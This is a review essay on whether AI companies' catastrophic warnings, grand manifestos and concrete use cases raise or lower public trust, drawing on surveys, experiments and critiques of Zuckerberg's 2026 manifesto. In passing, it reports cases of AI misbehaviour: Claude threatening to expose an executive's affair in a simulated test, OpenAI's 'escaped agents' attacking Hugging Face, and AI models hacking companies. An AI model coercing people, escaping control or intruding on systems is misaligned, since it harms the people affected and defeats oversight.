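The best-known claim in this literature is that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) links this asymmetry to public conflict over hazardous technologies. It attributes that conflict to the workings of participatory democracy, amplified by social and technological change, rather than to public ignorance. In the supporting study, as *Vulnerability or resilience* (2023) describes it, participants rated how news events about a large nuclear plant in their community would affect their trust. They rated bad events as having much more effect than good ones.

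One explanation comes from research on how people use advice from machines. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) suggests that people who trust an adviser expect every recommendation to be close to the truth, so a single bad one gives them a reason to reconsider. People who distrust an adviser expect its recommendations to be erratic and sometimes right, so a good one doesn't contradict their view. By the same logic, a company with a reputation for care would have a lot to lose from one scandal, and a company with a bad reputation could behave well for a long time before its critics saw anything that contradicted their view of it.

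Later studies found that the asymmetry depends on what people already think. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, ran two surveys about the nuclear power and food industries. People who distrusted an industry at the outset trusted it less than others did afterward, whether the news was good or bad. Those who distrusted the nuclear industry also judged the good news to be less good than others did, and found bad news more informative than good news.

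Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad events again affected trust more than good ones. But most of the British public opposed such food, so the pattern might only have reflected opponents interpreting events to fit their views. The results largely supported this explanation. People with clear views for or against the food interpreted events in line with those views, and bad events had more effect than good ones only among people with intermediate attitudes.

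This matters especially for Anthropic, because most Americans have no opinion of it. If they resemble the undecided people in Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey, Anthropic would lose more trust from bad news than it would gain from good news. A catastrophic warning is bad news about AI but could be good news about the company's honesty. Surveys about plant accidents and food scares don't show how people would weigh the two, so finding out would take experiments that use AI warnings.

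People in the British survey also named several things as important for maintaining their trust in how biotechnology was regulated: labels on genetically modified products, public consultation, a test that could detect such products, and company liability for any damage. Liability stands out because a company that accepts it has to pay if its assurances turn out to be false, so a company that privately expected trouble would be reluctant to agree.

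### What a warning is worth: an illustration

Accepting liability is a costly signal, an act that shows a company's motives because a company with other motives would be unlikely to bear the cost. Simple arithmetic, with figures invented for illustration, shows why talk is usually a much weaker signal.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that an AI company puts safety first and an 80 percent chance that it puts growth first. The company then warns that AI could cause a catastrophe. The listener assumes that 80 percent of safety-first firms would give such a warning, and that 50 percent of growth-first firms would too, perhaps because it makes their product sound powerful. Out of 100 firms, 16 of the 20 that put safety first would warn, and so would 40 of the 80 that put growth first. Since 16 of the 56 firms that warn put safety first, the warning raises the listener's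 estimate that this company does so from 20 percent to about 29 percent.

Now suppose the company gives up a large contract on safety grounds instead. (Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to lift its safeguards for the US government is the nearest real case.) The listener thinks half of safety-first firms would do this but only 5 percent of growth-first firms, because the contract would bring growth. Then 10 of the 20 safety-first firms and 4 of the 80 growth-first firms would give it up. The listener's belief that the company is safety-first rises to 10 out of 14, or about 71 percent.

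The rule behind both results is Bayes' theorem, which can be written in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (share of safety-first firms that would do it ÷ share of growth-first firms that would do it)

The listener starts with odds of 1 to 4, or 20 percent. The warning multiplies those odds by 1.6, and the contract multiplies them by 10. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely a trustworthy company is to perform the act than an untrustworthy one, so an act that few companies of either kind would perform can still be strong evidence. The table shows the result for several acts, each starting from 20 percent.

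| What the company does | Safety-first firms that would do it | Growth-first firms that would do it | Belief that it puts safety first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 80% | 50% | 29% |
| Issues no warning | 20% | 50% | 9% |
| Gives up the contract | 50% | 5% | 71% |
| Keeps the contract | 50% | 95% | 12% |
| Issues a warning, if both kinds warn equally often | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Issues a warning, if growth-first firms warn more often | 50% | 80% | 14% |

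If trustworthy and untrustworthy companies would issue warnings equally often, a warning doesn't change trust, however frightening or eloquent it is. If the listener thinks warnings are mainly a sales technique, the same words lower trust. Two people can therefore hear the same interview, reason correctly, and form opposite opinions of the speaker because they started with different beliefs about which companies give such interviews.

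If a warning would raise a listener's trust in a company, silence has to lower it, here by 11 points. That may be one reason executives keep issuing warnings that gain them little trust.

The figures also depend on how the listener describes what the company did. Most AI companies that warn of the danger also keep building. A listener who thinks most safety-first firms would stop building after such a warning might estimate that only 20 percent of them would warn and keep building, compared with 50 percent of growth-first firms. Trust would then fall to 9 percent, as it does when a company says nothing. An executive could answer that a careful company does more good by continuing to build AI than by leaving it to others, and a listener who accepts this will choose figures more favorable to the company.

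The warning changes the listener's beliefs about the product as well as the company's motives. Suppose it raises their estimate of the chance that AI is catastrophically dangerous from 10 to 30 percent, whatever the company's motives. The listener most fears a dangerous technology in the hands of a growth-first firm. Before the warning, the chance of that was 10 percent of 80 percent, or 8 percent. Afterward it is 30 percent of 71 percent, or about 21 percent. The listener now thinks better of the company but is much more worried about what it is doing, which is roughly how someone could believe an executive's warning and also want stricter rules for that executive's company.

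Assume that warning doesn't change how likely a firm is to give up contracts, whether or not it puts safety first. If the company both warns and gives up the contract, the listener's belief that it puts safety first reaches 80 percent, and the chance of the feared combination drops to 6 percent, a little below where it began. But if the warning convinces the listener that the danger is 50 percent likely, that chance is 10 percent, and the listener is more worried than before the company spoke, even though it gave up the contract.

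## What happens when people are warned that AI could be catastrophic?

Since late 2025, several groups of researchers have tested warnings about AI on volunteers. The researchers have learned a fair amount about how these warnings change people's views of AI, but almost nothing about how they affect views of the company giving the warning.

### Reading and hearing about catastrophe

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' opinions, and found that it made little difference. To check that one session of reading could change opinions, the researchers also gave 100 Americans a packet of seven or eight pages about catastrophic risks. It contained excerpts from an overview of such risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google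 to warn about AI, and an Anthropic report describing experiments in which its model Claude, placed in a simulated company, threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

The researchers kept the answers of the 97 people who passed a reading test. After reading the packet, they rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale, and their confidence that testing can make AI safe fell by 0.32 points.

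Hou and colleagues compared this group's answers before and after reading, but did not compare them directly with a control group's. Taking the survey twice could by itself have changed the answers. However, another 718 people took the same survey and were randomly assigned to read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems instead of the warnings. Their averages on both questions rose slightly. Relative to them, people who read the warnings dropped by about half a point on each question.

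The survey also included questions about humans losing control of AI, but the result is less clear. Agreement fell in every group between the earlier questions and the later ones, which described more extreme outcomes, such as humans being unable to turn AI off. It fell least among people who had read the warnings, so the warnings may have raised worry about losing control too.

People who read about catastrophic risks came away with less confidence in testing. This may be the most awkward of these results for an AI company, because Altman and Amodei have both followed their warnings with calls for independent testing.

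The survey's closest measure of attitudes toward AI companies was a set of scenarios in which AI caused some harm, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by how responsible each was. The packet hardly changed the developer's rank. The data were about three times as likely if the packet had no effect on that rank as if it had one. However, blame for a restaurant chatbot's mistake is very different from trust in Anthropic, and participants were not asked what they thought of the company, whose report they had just read.

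A live audience also became more worried, although less than the most striking figure suggests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk in March. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, moderated and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, attendees estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies went largely unimpeded.

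Of about 180 people who came, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, but they chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent gave the same answer both times.

Newcomers were easier to persuade than self-described experts. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

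The survey had no comparison group, and the speaker and moderator ran it themselves. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and people who have just spent an hour with a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Unlike Altman or Amodei, Soares doesn't sell the technology he warns about. His success with this audience is weak evidence of how an AI executive would do.

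### Concern is not the same as wanting to act

Kestin and Soares also asked their audience about the 2023 extinction statement. Agreement rose from 93 to 96 percent, and they cite a July 2023 YouGov poll in which 70 percent of American voters also agreed with it. But agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and in the poll that Jain presented, far more voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction than named it among their top issues.

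In October 2025, for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

When people rate messages one at a time, many give high marks to nearly everything. Trippenbach and colleagues avoided this with a best-worst choice method, also known as maximum difference scaling. Each question shows a few messages, and the respondent picks the most and least compelling. Suppose ten people see the same four messages and choose as follows (the figures are invented).

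| Message about | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 2 | -0.1 |
| Extinction | 1 | 6 | -0.5 |

A simple way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide the result by the number of times they saw it. For the jobs message, that is (5 - 1) ÷ 10, or +0.4. In the real test, each person answered 15 questions, each with four messages drawn at random from the 18, so every message appeared about 3,500 times.

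The scores in the example would add up to zero whatever the ten people chose. One message has to come last even if all four would lead everyone to sign a petition, and one has to come first even if none of them would. The method is good at ranking messages, but it can't show how well any of them works.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children came next and were the most consistent, while those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this last result by saying that existential risk did worst "across all demographics". It ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups.

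Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could also pull down the theme's average. This happened with mental health, where the average would have been about zero without a message about an AI therapist who made someone doubt what was real.

The result counts against talk of extinction more clearly than against catastrophic warnings in general, because the themes don't divide neatly into concrete and catastrophic ones. Weapons of mass destruction are a catastrophic subject, yet they outscored both inequality and mental health. Job loss can be a personal worry or, as in Amodei's forecasts, an upheaval for all of society.

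Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for extinction's low score: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that there is no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The score for weapons is hard to reconcile with the first and third explanations, since weapons of this kind threaten death and few Americans have any experience of them. They suggest that world events had made these weapons more salient that month.

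People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, the most successful theme, but they rarely saw job loss as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

All four researchers work for organizations with an interest in campaigning or policy. Trippenbach and Scala are at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize the public over AI, and their co-authors are at Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want stronger rules for AI. They also take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to lose. (Nor do they need to fear that it crowds out other worries, if the headline experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* are right.)

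The researchers ranked the messages by how much they made people want to press politicians to restrain AI developers, which limits what an AI company could learn from the ranking. A warning that chatbots endanger children could come first and be terrible for the reputation of a company that makes chatbots. In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, the researchers found that 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. But they did not measure whether any of the 18 messages changed this opinion.

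### Who gives the warning

The mayoral speech was more persuasive when it defied expectations, so it is reasonable to test whether an AI executive gains or loses from being the one to give the warning, but few people have done so.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. In late July, Engagious played a script to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened to show how they were responding. The script argued that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build AI, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

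In August Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with a real incident, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The new script persuaded conservatives as well as liberals, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

This may well be evidence that people discount what executives say and respond to what happens, but Engagious gives no number of participants, no scores and no sponsor. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with a more successful one that AI is dehumanizing, and admitted that the dangers sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped with conservatives.

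Even without those changes, the two rounds would not have isolated the effect of the speaker, because Engagious replaced an appeal to authority with a story about a real event. If the July script had quoted three university scientists, conservatives might have been just as unmoved. They may also have started out less worried, since Pew found that Republicans are now less wary of AI than Democrats. In that case, their resistance in July could reflect doubts about the danger more than doubts about the three men.

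Participants also disbelieved many of the promises in a rival, optimistic script, so they were not simply receptive to anything dramatic. In July they supported all six regulations that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The executives' warnings seem to have been unnecessary to win support, at least for those proposals.

Americans say they would rather take guidance from outside the industry. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, the sources that respondents trusted on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. AI companies did less badly when respondents were asked who should determine how superhuman AI develops, coming fourth after international scientific organizations, national regulators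 and independent scientific organizations.

People's answers about whom they would rather hear from are only a rough guide to who persuades them. A person may sincerely prefer to hear from a professor and still react the same way to an identical warning from Altman. To test this, researchers have to show people the same warning attributed to different speakers.

Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an April 2026 experiment in which 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock post on Weibo, a Chinese social network, about a risk of AI. The experiment randomly varied whether the risk was visible or invisible and which of six sources the post came from: scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system. Participants reported their trust in AI and in science before and after reading,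 as well as their fear of AI and how credible they found the information. The description published with the data gives no results.

The experiment could show whether a warning is less credible when it comes from an AI company, but only if the difference is fairly large. Zhang had about 106 people for each source. By a common rule of thumb, that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers vary) between any two sources. The experiment would probably miss a smaller but still important disadvantage for AI companies. Results from a Chinese panel also might not carry over to the United States, because trust in AI varies so much between countries.

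### Warnings inside the product

AI companies also warn people in their products, usually with a short line such as "AI can make mistakes". These notices concern everyday errors rather than the end of humanity, but they have an advantage for research because experimenters can measure how much people trust the product they were warned about.

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the standard line. The other four first went through cards that described specific risks of using chatbots, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some of these groups read about risks specific to health, and some also read about how chatbots work and why that leads to errors. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations and rated their trust in "AI assistants like ChatGPT or similar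 tools".

Trust averaged 2.73 on a five-point scale among people who saw the cards and 3.13 among those who did not, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust further than the general ones. Explaining how chatbots work had no clear effect.

The ratings covered the three parts of trust that Peters, Covello and McCallum identified. People who saw the cards thought chatbots were less competent, less honest and less interested in their well-being. This doesn't count against the idea that admitting faults makes a speaker seem more honest, because the researchers disclosed the faults, while people rated the honesty of the chatbots. If OpenAI had published the same cards itself, people might have trusted ChatGPT less but trusted the company more for its candor.

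The cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Their confidence averaged 3.85, compared with 3.97 in the group that saw only the standard line, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Many wrote that they would be more careful, but few said what they would check or how. A warning about extinction seems likely to do even worse, since it gives ordinary listeners nothing to check.

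Some participants compared the cards with their own experience. One objected that "This AI gives substantially worse responses than any I have used". If Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher are right that confidence rests on past performance, we would expect people to respond to a concrete message this way. So a specific warning can fail to persuade satisfied customers, because their own experience is evidence against it. For emotional companionship, people preferred chatbots to searching the web whether or not they had seen the cards.

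Lower trust was not necessarily a bad outcome. In the group that saw only the standard line, the people who knew least about how chatbots work trusted them most, and the cards brought less knowledgeable people's trust closer to everyone else's. The Committee on Risk Perception and Communication judges communication by whether it helps people understand a matter better, and by that standard the result counts partly in the notices' favor.

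Zhou and colleagues ran the most rigorous of these experiments, with a control group and preregistered hypotheses. But the control group skipped the cards, so some of the difference may come from the other participants having spent several minutes thinking about what goes wrong. Those participants also saw the cards only once, and the effect may fade.

### What nobody has measured

None of these results directly shows whether trust in a company changes when that company issues a warning. The table lists who gave each warning and what the researchers measured.

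| Source | Who gave the warning | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | A nonprofit, a newspaper and Anthropic, in one packet | Views of AI's effect on society, of safety testing and of blame for harm |
| Kestin and Soares | A critic of AI development | Estimated chance of catastrophe, and how much priority it deserves |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No comparison of speakers | Which messages would most make people act |
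| Engagious | Three executives, then a real incident | How persuasive a case for regulation was |
| Zhou and colleagues | The researchers | Trust in chatbots, and confidence about when to use them |
| Zhang | Six sources, including AI companies | Trust in AI and in science, fear, and the credibility of the information |

These measures may not all rise and fall together, so we can't fill the gap by assuming they do. Someone who read the packet on catastrophic risks could have decided both that AI is bad for society and that Anthropic deserves respect for publishing an embarrassing experiment. One of the horrified participants in August could have concluded that OpenAI was reckless, that the whole industry was, or that OpenAI was at least being open about it. A survey that measured only how worried Karpf was about AI would have counted Amodei's essay as a success and missed that it made Karpf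 trust Amodei less.

A fairly simple experiment could separate these reactions. Three randomly assigned groups would read the same warning of catastrophe, attributed to Anthropic, a rival company or a university scientist. A fourth group would read a message from Anthropic about a specific safeguard, and a fifth would read nothing about AI. All five groups would then rate the danger of AI and, separately, Anthropic's competence, honesty and concern for others.

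Comparing the first group with the fifth would show what Anthropic gains or loses by giving the warning. Comparing the first with the fourth would show whether a plain statement about a safeguard does better. Comparing the first with the second and third would show whether Anthropic's reputation suffers just as much when someone else gives the warning. A company can't prevent other people from warning about its products, so if its reputation suffers either way, it has less to lose by speaking first.

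Reading a warning once would not reproduce the effect of hearing such warnings for years, and people who already follow the industry might not react at all. But the experiment would need only about 400 people in each group, or 2,000 in all, to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, less than half the size of the difference Zhou and colleagues found. Pew questioned more than twice that many people about AI in February 2026.

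## Do grand promises work better or worse than concrete uses?

Hannah Wong, who led communications at OpenAI until early 2026, told an audience in August that technology executives should stop publishing manifestos and start telling people how their products will help. "Companies need to do more showing and less telling," she said, according to The National's *'Stop with the manifestos', OpenAI's former communications director says*. She objected in particular to executives who say AI will create opportunities for everyone just after laying off a couple of thousand people. She said this produces a credibility gap, meaning that the audience sees a difference between what a company says and what it does.

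Wong's advice is partly about style and partly about conduct, and a company could follow one part without the other. Posting a charming video about planning a garden with its chatbot probably wouldn't improve the image of a company that has just laid off thousands of people. Wong praised Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, after the moderator admired how he explains what AI will do for society, so she doesn't seem to oppose large claims as such. She also wants companies to have people organizing in local communities, because "You're never going to win an argument by just talking at people." Wong knows from the inside how companies write these messages, but she offered no figures on how the public receives them.

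### Zuckerberg's future for everyone

A few weeks before Wong spoke, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *The Future is for Everyone*, a manifesto of about 6,500 words dated August 10, 2026. He predicts that people will be able to use superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, within a few years. He thinks the main danger is that a few companies, governments or AI systems will control it, and he proposes giving it to everyone. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage even with a bad case, but justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone had one. He reasons similarly about cybersecurity, business and even the loss of human control over AI, expecting many AI agents with different goals to keep one another in check.

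Zuckerberg expects this to bring faster economic growth and, over time, more jobs. He and his wife once hoped to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now thinks that will be possible much sooner. He also criticizes his rivals' pessimism, saying he doesn't understand why anyone who believes AI will eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

But Zuckerberg had already followed some of Wong's advice, because parts of the essay are small and specific. He writes that his AI agent plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter at weekends and orders the ingredients. He also mentions that teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, the site of a large new Meta data center, each got a $50,000 bonus in 2026, which he attributes to tax revenue from the project.

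According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he also announced a fund that starts with $1 billion for US communities where Meta owns and operates data centers, and will benefit teachers, first responders, and energy and water infrastructure. The advertising trade site PPC Land puts Meta's quarterly advertising revenue at $59.36 billion, so the company takes in $1 billion about every day and a half. People in a small town would still notice their share. However, the fund is a fairly weak sign of Meta's motives, because Meta needs towns to accept its data centers and a company that cared only about growth might have done the same.

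### Scale, vagueness or author

Critics attacked the essay for nearly opposite reasons. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that critics derided it as fantastical, which is an objection to its scale. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, took the vision seriously. He noted that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked what made Meta think anyone could control something far more capable. For that reason, he wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI.

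John Rougeux, a strategy consultant, thought the essay's problem was vagueness. In Breaking Static's *Meta's Manifesto Mistake*, he describes it as a long list of general statements that few people would dispute, and complains that Zuckerberg never defines superintelligence. This seems right about the promises, since hardly anyone opposes affordable tools or strong privacy. It is less fair to the policies, because Zuckerberg takes several positions that plenty of people would dispute. He argues that delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead, that companies should be free to train their models on the outputs of other companies' models, and that an AI system directing its own goals is not inherently harmful as long as the overall balance of power favors people.

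Most of the critics objected to Zuckerberg and his company. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Austin (2026), formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, found the idea of a public empowered by technology compelling but could not reconcile it with Meta's behavior. Zuckerberg recommends a balance of power while Meta spends tens of millions of dollars to oppose candidates who want to regulate AI. He promises care for the environment, but Meta had left a corporate renewable energy initiative weeks earlier.

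Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg about the importance of open-source AI, whose key components anyone can examine and modify, but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used its systems. Rougeux asked why anyone should believe another promise of individual empowerment from Zuckerberg when he says nothing about the harms of social media. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in Zuckerberg's essay and none of "advertising", "Facebook" or "Instagram". 404 Media said in *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* that he posts such essays every so often to serve his company.

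Zuckerberg's concrete details did not protect him from these critics, and some of the details gave Austin something to attack. Austin hoped that the Louisiana teachers would not have to spend their bonuses on health care because of pollution from the data center. Austin also suspected that the promised free AI agents would be paid for by advertisers, who might then steer the agents' advice. It is harder to criticize a promise of shared prosperity in this way.

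All of these critics write or campaign about technology, and most responded within days. Ordinary readers may have liked the essay better, although many people who heard about it probably saw only a headline.

Zuckerberg had also written at length about humanity in "Building Global Community", published in February 2017. He said that Facebook would develop the social infrastructure for a global community that works for everyone and is supportive, safe, informed, civically engaged and inclusive. In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. The data had been collected years before the essay, but anyone who remembered Zuckerberg's promise of a safe community could now compare it with what had happened to users' data.

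Zuckerberg mostly promised a community in 2017 and a personal assistant in 2026, which may be why 404 Media thought his new future sounded "less social than ever". The blogger Jeremy Daly recalled another of his visions, the virtual world called the metaverse, but granted that AI is already useful in ways the metaverse never was. The reception of Zuckerberg's essay is poor evidence about manifestos in general, both because of this history and because Morning Consult had found Meta AI to be the most distrusted of ten AI brands.

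### Two visions from 2024

Altman and Amodei had less history of this kind when they published their visions of the future in the autumn of 2024. Altman's "The Intelligence Age" is about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" is about ten times that. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares the two essays closely.

Amodei begins by explaining why he had mostly avoided this kind of writing. He thought he could do more good by concentrating on the risks, and he worried that AI companies that talk about the technology's amazing benefits "can come off like propagandists". He also disliked leaders who spoke as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation, and he wanted to avoid the trappings of science fiction, which make people take the subject less seriously. He then predicts that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years,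 preventing Alzheimer's disease, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan.

Barkett argues that Amodei uses the same techniques he has just criticized, and that Altman's much shorter essay uses them too. Both men present advanced AI as the next stage of human progress, which makes it look less like the result of decisions by particular companies and investors. Altman reduces the history of the research to the words "deep learning worked". Both concede that there are risks but don't scale back their predictions. Both also describe a future that seems to need companies like theirs, without discussing what those companies stand to earn from it.

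Barkett may be a little hard on Amodei, who lists five limits on what even a very intelligent AI can do, such as the speed of physical experiments and a lack of data. Barkett accepts that this is a real attempt at analysis but thinks it mainly makes guesses look like calculations. A reader tired of hype might still find Amodei more credible for his caveats, just as skeptical students in Hernandez and colleagues' experiment found a cable company more credible when it admitted a weakness. Barkett suspects the caveats do have this effect and sees it as part of the problem. But Barkett studied the essays, not their readers, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the essays persuaded anyone.

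Barkett also suggests that the two essays are alike because their authors' companies are in the same position, not just because of personal choices. Two essays are very little evidence for this, and Zuckerberg's fits the pattern only in part. He too describes AI as the latest in a series of advances that left humanity better off, and he lists the risks before explaining why wide distribution is the answer to most of them. But Amodei barely mentions Anthropic, while Zuckerberg says outright that Meta is the company most focused on superintelligence for everyone and that its rivals' success would favor large institutions. Being open about this earned him no obvious credit, though it might have helped to mention advertising too.

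### Large aims that people can picture

A promise can be large without being abstract, though people arguing over manifestos tend to confuse the two qualities. Preventing Alzheimer's is an enormous aim, but anyone who has cared for a parent with the disease knows what it would mean. Even a promise about one person's life can be hard to picture. The table gives an example of each combination of size and abstractness.

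| | Abstract | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Large | "An abundance of personal agency" (Zuckerberg) | Preventing Alzheimer's disease (Amodei) |
| Small | Helping you "accomplish more than you could otherwise" (Zuckerberg) | Planning recipes for a weekend's baking (Zuckerberg) |

Americans seem to prefer promises that are both large and concrete. In its survey, Anthropic asked people to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, so each hope would have received about 18 percent if everyone had answered at random. Curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's came first, at 48 percent, followed by helping people with disabilities, at 36 percent. Only 23 percent chose making technological progress, an equally large but much vaguer aim. Therapy and reducing loneliness came last, even though a lonely person talking to a chatbot is easy to picture.

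These answers show what people want rather than what they expect. In focus groups that Engagious held in July and August 2026, participants disbelieved many of the claims in an optimistic script about rapid improvements in health and longevity, food production and the economy. They also doubted that AI would solve the problem of its own energy use. Someone who has lost a relative to cancer, for example, may want a cure more than anything else AI could provide, but may have heard too many promises of one to believe another.

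The same participants rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children, a specific use that closely matches Zuckerberg's promise of a tutor with "unlimited patience". People in the groups worried about AI's effects on children's education and development, so they may have understood the idea and disliked it. But the script is only a rough guide to what companies could achieve, because Engagious used it as the opposition to a case for regulation, and a company promoting its own product might have written a better one.

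### What worked at NASA

The best evidence for mission language comes from research on employees. In *I'm Not Mopping the Floors, I'm Putting a Man on the Moon*, Carton (2018) asked why an organization's grandest aims inspire some employees and discourage others. Carton argues that an aim like advancing science inspires people because it is broad and timeless, but those same qualities keep them from seeing how it relates to their own work. An employee who builds electrical circuits may find the work more trivial by comparison.

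Carton used documents, recordings and interviews from NASA to study how President Kennedy dealt with this problem in the early 1960s. Kennedy first reduced NASA's three ultimate aims to one, advancing science by exploring the solar system. He then turned attention to a goal people could picture and check, landing a man on the moon before 1970. The Mercury, Gemini and Apollo programs were the few milestones along the way. Finally, Kennedy presented the landing as a symbol of the larger aim, so that people working on the landing could feel they were advancing science.

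Carton reports that NASA employees gradually came to describe routine work as putting a man on the moon. The janitor's remark in Carton's title is apocryphal, according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, but Carton found real employees who expressed similar feelings. Carton acknowledges that NASA was an extreme case. The Cold War gave its work unusual importance, and because the landing succeeded, employees who had bad experiences may be harder to find in the records.

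In an earlier study, *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future*, Carton, Murphy and Clark examined records from 151 hospitals and ran an experiment with 62 groups of full-time employees. Performance benefited most when leaders used many words that evoke images and named only a few values. The explanation is that people picture "laugh" in much the same way but can interpret "enjoy" in many ways. Each added value gives employees another way to interpret the leader's vision, so they end up working toward different goals.

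Carton and colleagues also found that leaders tend to describe the future in abstract terms and list too many values. A likely reason, according to Knowledge at Wharton, is that people tend to think abstractly when they imagine the distant future, which Carton and another researcher, Lucas, call the "blurry vision bias."

Zuckerberg's essay meets these standards only in part. The baking and the teachers' bonuses are easy to picture. But he offers three principles (individual empowerment, invention and balance of power) as well as liberty, open inquiry, free enterprise and equal opportunity, so readers could come away with quite different ideas of what Meta is for. He also gives no test of when everyone will have "personal superintelligence", whereas anyone in 1970 could say whether a man had landed on the moon.

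These studies looked at how well employees worked together and how meaningful they found their work, not at whether grand promises earn the public's trust. NASA's employees had also chosen to work there and could help bring about the landing. Most people can do nothing to speed up an AI cure for Alzheimer's, and some expect the same technology to take their jobs. Mission language may therefore succeed with a company's staff and recruits but fail with everyone else.

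### Real uses and advertisements

If people want cures but doubt promises, a company might do better to point to something AI has already done. *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics* (Scribner, 2026) describes a Morning Consult poll that comes close to testing this. In September, 1,522 American adults reviewed 65 real examples of useful AI, and the share who trusted AI rose from 41 percent beforehand to 55 percent afterward.

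Scribner lists five examples of AI use that each led 54 to 56 percent of people to say they trusted AI more. All five involve protecting someone. A tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs identified over 130,000 veterans at risk and helped them get care. A Mayo Clinic tool spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis, and a Johns Hopkins system cut deaths from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by about 20 percent. The other two examples are fraud detection and early warning of disasters.

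The rise of 14 points probably overstates the effect. After dozens of favorable stories, people can guess which answer the pollster wants, and Scribner mentions no comparison group that read something else. Nobody read a manifesto either, so the poll can't show that real uses work better than grand promises. The question was also about trust in AI, not in the companies that make it. If the Mayo Clinic uses AI to find a patient's cancer early, the patient will probably credit the clinic rather than the AI company.

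Still, the pancreatic cancer example concerns the hope that came first in Anthropic's survey, and it describes something a doctor can already check. A company that wants people to believe AI will one day cure cancer could reasonably start with that example.

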